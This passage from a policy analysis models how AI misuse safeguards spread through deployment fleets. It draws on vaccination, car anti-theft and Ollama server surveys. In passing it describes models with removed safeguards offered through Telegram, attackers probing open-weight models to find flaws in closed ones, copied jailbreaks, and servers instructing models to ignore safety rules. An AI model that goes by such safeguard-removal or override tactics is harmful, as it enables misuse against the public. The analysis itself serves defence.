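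The argument from lack of skill has become weaker, because other people have already removed the safeguards from some models and published the results. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to the messaging service Telegram, where people without technical knowledge can chat with an altered model. At least one company sells access to such models. The remaining obstacles are lack of interest, reluctance to use unfamiliar tools, and the gap in capability.

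Unprotected models can also weaken the safeguards on other systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, whose developers would be more likely to notice repeated probing. A large supply of unprotected models could therefore lower e as well as raise d.

Nobody appears to have measured d for AI misuse. Researchers could follow Vu and colleagues and check whether downloads of altered models and visits to unfiltered services rise in the weeks after a popular service tightens its filters. They would need to compare the increase with the drop in blocked requests, since many people download these models for legitimate reasons.

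Both sides of the argument could be right about different groups of misusers. Suppose 90% of misusers are casual, and only 20% of them switch to an unprotected model when a safeguard blocks them. The other 10% are determined, and 90% of them switch. With coverage and efficacy both at 90%, safeguards prevent 59% of incidents. But if the determined misusers would have done 80% of the harm, and unprotected models are just as useful to them, the same safeguards reduce total harm by only 19%.

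## Legacy deployments and fleet turnover

Even if every new AI system carried a safeguard from tomorrow, people would keep using the old ones, and misusers looking for an unprotected system would still find one. The threshold formula gives the coverage needed to end chains of misuse, but the time a fleet takes to reach that coverage depends mainly on how fast new deployments replace old ones.

### From rollout to coverage

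Four quantities determine how quickly the safeguard spreads through the fleet. The rollout fraction, p, is the share of newly started deployments that carry the safeguard from the first day. Operators switch deployments off at the retirement rate, m, so a mean life of two years gives an m of 0.5 a year. The fleet grows at a rate g, and r is the share of the old fleet that operators retrofit with the safeguard at the start.

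In a fleet of N deployments, operators retire m × N a year and start (m + g) × N, which replaces the retired ones and adds the growth. A share p of the new deployments carry the safeguard. At the same time, some protected deployments retire, and growth dilutes the rest. Coverage, f, therefore changes at the rate

df/dt = p × (m + g) − f × (m + g) = (m + g) × (p − f)

The closer f gets to p, the more slowly it moves. If f starts at r, the solution is

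f(t) = p − (p − r) × exp(−(m + g) × t)

where exp is the exponential function. Setting f(t) equal to the threshold f* gives the time needed to reach it:

t* = ln((p − r) / (p − f*)) / (m + g)

The table uses a threshold of 70%, which is the share of the fleet that must carry a safeguard with 95% efficacy when R0 is 3. Deployments last two years on average, and the fleet does not grow. All these values are illustrative.

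| Rollout fraction p | Years to 70% coverage, no retrofit | Years to 70% coverage, half the old fleet retrofitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 70% or less | never | never |

Turnover alone can't raise coverage above p, the fraction of new deployments that carry the safeguard, so it can't take coverage past the 70% threshold if p is 70% or less. A large retrofit can start coverage above the threshold, but turnover then pulls it back toward p. If operators retrofit 80% of the old fleet but only 60% of new deployments carry the safeguard, coverage starts at 80% and falls below 70% after 1.4 years.

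Coverage rises faster when the fleet grows, because new deployments are added without waiting for old ones to retire. If the fleet doubles every year and p is 90%, coverage reaches 70% after 1.3 years instead of 3.0. But growth doesn't remove old deployments, and a tenth of the new ones are unprotected too. After three years, the fleet is eight times as large and coverage is 87%, which is enough to end chains of misuse in this example. Someone looking for an unprotected deployment still has as many to choose from as at the start.

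The formula assumes that a deployment is equally likely to retire at any age. If every deployment instead lasted exactly two years, coverage would rise in a straight line and reach 70% after about 1.6 years. If most deployments retired early and a few lasted for many years, coverage would rise quickly at first and then stall.

Turnover is also too slow to stop an outbreak already under way. In the example with a p of 90% and no growth, R is still about 2 after one year and 1.4 after two. A jailbreak that people copy every week would finish spreading long before then. Replacing the fleet only affects whether later jailbreaks can spread.

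### Deployments that nobody replaces

Some deployments may never retire or receive an update, such as a forgotten server that still answers requests. Let L be their share of the fleet. The other deployments then have to make up for them, and the coverage they need is

f* / (1 − L)

If L is 20%, then 87.5% of the rest of the fleet must carry the safeguard to meet a 70% threshold. When p is 90%, reaching the threshold takes 7.2 years instead of 3.0, because coverage among the replaceable deployments has to come very close to its limit. At that p, the fleet never reaches the threshold if L is above 22%. If L is above 30%, the fleet can't reach it even if every replaceable deployment carries the safeguard.

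### Safeguards that wear off during the rollout

Suppose now that a safeguard stops working in existing deployments at a rate w, so that it lasts 1/w years on average. New deployments come with a version that works. Coverage, counting only working safeguards, then changes at the rate (m + g) × (p − f) − w × f, and it settles where this is zero:

long-run coverage = p × (m + g) / (m + g + w)

The fraction has the same form as the duration term in McLean and Blower's formula for vaccines, with new deployments in place of people newly at risk. The table gives the result for a p of 90% and no growth.

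| Mean life of a deployment | Safeguard lasts 10 years on average | 4 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 72% | 60% |
| 2 years | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 4 years | 64% | 45% | 30% |

Slow replacement delays the rise in coverage. It also lowers the level at which coverage settles, because more deployments run with a safeguard that no longer works. If deployments last two years on average, the safeguard has to last at least seven years on average for coverage to stay above 70%.

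Updating deployments can substitute for replacing them. If deployments and safeguards each last two years, long-run coverage is 45%. Coverage rises to 82% if each deployment without a working safeguard also receives an update after six months on average.

In the equation, safeguards fail at different times, but a published jailbreak can defeat every copy of a safeguard at once. If only new deployments contain the repair, coverage drops to zero and takes another three years to reach 70%. A new jailbreak every two years would keep coverage below the threshold.

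Cattle herds show the combined effect of replacement and waning immunity. Ssematimba, Jores and Mariner (2015), in *Mathematical Modelling of the Transmission Dynamics of Contagious Bovine Pleuropneumonia*, modelled a lung disease with an R0 of 4.5, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 77.8%. In the model, a susceptible animal replaces each one that dies. Farmers vaccinate once a year, but the vaccine protects for only about eight months.

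At the model's rates, an animal lives about five years on average if the disease doesn't kill it. If a vaccination round protects 90% of a herd, ordinary replacement alone would take protection below the herd immunity threshold after about nine months, before the next annual round. Loss of immunity is the larger problem here. Adding it shortens the time to about four months, and fewer than one animal in ten is still protected by the next round.

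Ssematimba and colleagues simulated effectively vaccinating 90% of the animals each year with this vaccine. The disease died out within ten years in only 23% of simulations, compared with 7% when farmers did nothing. Only combined programmes did much better, with the disease dying out in 67% to 98% of simulations when the vaccine lasted at least 18 months, effective coverage was at least 75%, and farmers tested animals yearly and removed infected ones. They also suggest that farmers wait until a herd is free of disease before adding animals, since susceptible newcomers keep the infection going. The equivalent for AI would be to hold off on new unprotected deployments while a jailbreak that works on them is circulating.

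Selinger, Dimitrov and colleagues (2019), in *The future of a partially effective HIV vaccine*, compared slow rollout with other limitations by adding them one at a time to a simulated South African vaccination campaign. The campaign vaccinates everyone aged 18 to 34, and then each new group of 18-year-olds. They counted the infections it would prevent between 2027 and 2047.

| Limitation added | Infections prevented |
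|---|---|
| None: perfect, lasting protection for the whole target group at once | 89% |
| The first campaign takes five years | 79% |
| Protection lasts only ten years | 66% |
| Protection is partial and fades | 20% |
| Only 60% of people take the vaccine | 14% |

The five-year rollout reduces the benefit by 10 percentage points, while partial and fading protection reduces it by 46. These figures depend partly on the order in which the reductions are applied, since less benefit remains by the end. But even in relative terms, slow rollout removes about a ninth of the benefit and weak protection removes more than two thirds of what remains. Rushing out a safeguard that people will soon defeat could therefore achieve less than taking longer to release a durable one.

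### Steering locks on all cars or only on new ones

Cars offer the best evidence of what happens when a safeguard reaches a fleet at different speeds, because governments have required anti-theft devices several times. Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* compares three countries that introduced locks to stop a thief from steering a parked car.

West Germany required anti-theft locks on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and on all existing ones by the end of June 1962. Motor vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. An earlier study had reported a 63% fall, but Webb attributes that figure to the study having counted motorcycles in the 1960 total and not in the 1963 total. Thefts per registered vehicle kept falling for six years after the rule took effect.

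Britain put the locks only on new cars, first on new models in 1970 and then on all new cars in 1971. Thefts of motor vehicles rose by 42% between 1969 and 1973. The locks protected the cars that had them, since new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles to 5.1%. But thieves turned to older cars, whose risk of theft nearly doubled.

In 1973, 37% of cars in London had the locks, and researchers expected the share to reach 81% by 1980. If coverage starts at 37% and every new car has a lock, the turnover formula gives 75% to 79% by 1980, close to the forecast. The rate of theft in England and Wales levelled off after 1980, but thefts of property from inside vehicles doubled over the following decade. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* concludes that the locks "checked rather than halted" rising crime.

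The United States also fitted only new cars, from 1969. By 1974, protected cars made up 58% of cars on the road but 45% of those stolen, which implies that thieves took a protected car about 41% less often than an unprotected one. Part of this gap may exist because owners of older cars more often park on the street in high-crime areas. Webb attributes the stronger American results partly to faster fleet turnover, but under the turnover formula his coverage figures imply only slightly different rates, about 15% to 17% a year in the United States and 13% to 15% in London.

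The German case suggests that covering the whole fleet quickly may prevent more thefts than the protection of each individual car would add up to. Webb cites the argument that it destroyed a "car theft culture" among young people, who no longer had easy cars to learn on. In the terms of the threshold formula, fewer thefts would have meant fewer new thieves. German thieves did move to mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70% of vehicle thefts by 1980. But when a helmet law made those harder to steal unnoticed, thieves did not return to cars. This fits the argument, though a comparison of three countries with different crime trends and statistics can't establish it.

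### Electronic immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with the device had already risen from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) estimates the device's effect using thefts of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008.

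Their working paper reports that cars with the device had a 72% lower risk of theft than cars without it, that the risk to unprotected cars rose by 26% once protected ones were on sale, and that the net reduction was 46%. These figures are differences between logarithms, which the paper treats as percentages. The correct percentages are 51%, 30% and 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40% and calculates that preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars, at €50 each.

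Unlike the British steering locks, the immobiliser clearly reduced overall theft, even though thieves shifted to older cars. But van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years, and few owners retrofitted the device. Among cars built before it became standard, at most 10% of those for sale in 2012 had one.

About ten years after the immobiliser appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. The immobiliser began to lose its effect well before the last cars without one had left the road. But reprogramming takes preparation and technical knowledge, so it helps occasional thieves less than a copied jailbreak helps occasional misusers of AI.

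The Dutch figures also test the assumption that retirement doesn't depend on age. If cars last 14.5 years on average, as van Ours and Vollaard assume, and the immobiliser became standard around 1996, the turnover formula gives coverage of about 62% in 2010, but the actual share was almost 90%. One likely reason is that people scrap few young cars and most very old ones, so coverage is closer to the result of the straight-line calculation.

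In the United States, where no rule required immobilisers, coverage rose much more slowly, and about a third of cars had one in 2010. According to Farrell and Brown (2015), car theft in Australia and Canada fell earlier in the regions that introduced immobilisers earlier. Parts of both countries also required them on existing cars.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Hyundai and Kia continued to sell many cars without immobilisers in the United States long after other makers had stopped. Among 2015 models, immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundais and Kias and 96% of other makes. Around 2021, people began posting videos on social media that showed how to steal the cars without them. By the second half of 2023, insurance claims for theft of Hyundais and Kias were more than 11 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting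 Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers.

The weakness had existed for a decade when the method for exploiting it spread, much as a published jailbreak does. The two companies couldn't replace millions of cars, so in February 2023 they began offering a software retrofit that stops the engine from starting without the key.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, compared upgraded cars with eligible cars without the upgrade. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) finds 46% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars and 52% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. The comparison adjusts for the driver's age, the state and the model, but not for other precautions that careful owners may take.

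Vandalism claims were 50% higher for upgraded cars. Thieves may have broken a window or damaged the steering column before discovering that the car wouldn't start. For those owners, the upgrade made the incident less costly but didn't prevent it. The upgrade also works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, which many people don't do habitually.

By December 2024, about 40% of the eligible cars in HLDI's records had the upgrade. The carmakers had put the figure at about 60% that July. HLDI's records may include cars that are no longer on the road, which would explain some of the gap. Some versions can't take the upgrade because they lack an alarm system, so they form part of L until their owners scrap them.

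Theft claims for eligible cars fell by about 70% between the peak in mid-2023 and December 2024. If the upgrade was 46% effective and 40% of eligible cars had it, it would directly prevent only about 18% of thefts, or 28% if 60% had it. Most of the fall must have another explanation, and claims also fell for cars without the upgrade.

Herd immunity is one possible explanation. If each theft inspired 1.2 others, cutting that number by 18% would bring it just below 1, and the craze would die out among protected and unprotected cars alike. But crazes also end when people lose interest. IIHS reported that the rise in claims had already nearly stopped in late 2023, when fewer than a third of eligible cars had the upgrade. There is no comparable place where the upgrade wasn't offered, so the figures fit either explanation.

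### Counting deployments or weighing them

The immobiliser had its largest effect on the cheapest cars, where it roughly halved the risk of theft. It had little measurable effect on executive models, which thieves already stole about four times as often. A safeguard can therefore be in every new car and still help least where the risk is greatest. The share of AI deployments with a safeguard can be just as misleading as a measure of protection.

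To calculate R, an analyst should weight each deployment by the share of misuse attempts that reach it. To calculate total harm, the analyst should multiply that share by the harm a successful attempt can do there, which depends on how capable the model is.

Suppose legacy deployments make up 30% of a fleet but attract half of all attempts, because misusers prefer them. Coverage is then 70% by count but only 50% by attempts, which may be too low to end chains of misuse. If the older models allow only a fifth as much harm per incident, coverage by potential harm is 83%.

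A survey of real servers shows how uneven the weights may be. *Silent Brothers*, by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, covers 293 days of scanning for computers that were open to the internet and running Ollama, a popular free program for running downloaded models on one's own computer. The scans found 175,108 such computers. The 13% that appeared in more than 100 scans accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, while 36% appeared only once.

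Suppose, for illustration, that the frequently seen computers keep the same model for four years on average and the others for three months. With a p of 90%, coverage by count would reach 70% after about six months. If each group is weighted by its share of sightings, reaching 70% would take almost five years. Counting computers would therefore make the rollout look successful long before most of the activity was behind a safeguard. However, how often scanners see a computer is only a rough guide to its use, since one that is always on may still receive few requests.

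### How old are AI fleets?

Turnover matters least for hosted models, because the company that runs them can update or switch off every copy at once. The company may still choose to delay turnover by keeping an old version available for customers whose software depends on it.

Downloaded models have no such switch. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found 320,102 publicly reachable AI services in April 2025, across 15 programs for running or using models. Of these, 88,257 ran on Amazon's servers and more than 100,000 were spread across many smaller hosts. They note that large platforms can enforce rules and install fixes efficiently, while practices among the smaller hosts vary widely.

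Even the size of this fleet is uncertain. The next table adds counts from Censys' *Ollama Drama* and from *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a survey by LeakIX, a service that searches for insecure servers.

| Survey | Period | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in a search engine for internet devices | 155,423 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Computers found that day | about 21,100 |
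| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Computers seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers that anyone can use without a password | 12,269 |

These surveys count machines in different ways, so the low figure for 2026 doesn't show that the fleet is shrinking. A count over many months includes computers that were online only briefly, and may count the same one twice if its internet address changes. A search engine's index can contain many entries for one machine. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services of various kinds behind two addresses. None of the surveys covers private installations that outsiders can't reach, which may be far more numerous.

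The surveys show more clearly how far operators fall behind on updates. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in its survey, or 8%, still ran versions with a serious flaw catalogued in 2024. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet*, an undated report from a security company, found the latest stable release on only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 servers. The two results are compatible because a server can have the fix for an old flaw and still be several releases behind.

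If 8% of the fleet were never patched, 76% of the rest would need the safeguard to reach a 70% threshold overall. That is manageable, but a safeguard against misuse may spread less easily than a security patch. Operators install patches to protect themselves, whereas a filter that refuses requests mainly protects other people, and some operators don't want one. SentinelLABS found at least 201 computers with standing instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules.

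The default settings of a program like Ollama strongly affect p. Ollama has no built-in password protection, and its maintainers have repeatedly declined to add it, recommending separate software. LeakIX argues that most users will never install that software, and compares Ollama to earlier database programs. MongoDB changed its defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 open databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms. A safer default raises p immediately, because new users get it without doing anything, but existing servers don't change until their owners update them.

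The models in use also change slowly. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 remained the three most common families throughout the period SentinelLABS studied, although Google and Alibaba had released successors to Gemma2 and Qwen2 by the spring of 2025. Each family name covers several versions, so the ranking doesn't show exactly how old the models are. Operators also tend to add models without deleting old ones, and the average number per computer rose from three to four during the year. Someone who installs a safeguarded model may therefore keep an unprotected one beside it.

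Unlike old car designs, old models can gain new users. Nobody builds new cars to a 1990 design, so once a rule takes effect, p (the share of new units with the safeguard) is close to 100% and the remaining unprotected cars gradually wear out. A model's files don't wear out, and anyone can start a new deployment from a copy that is several years old. If 40% of new deployments run older, unprotected models, p is 60%, and coverage never reaches 70% even if every developer puts the safeguard in every new release.
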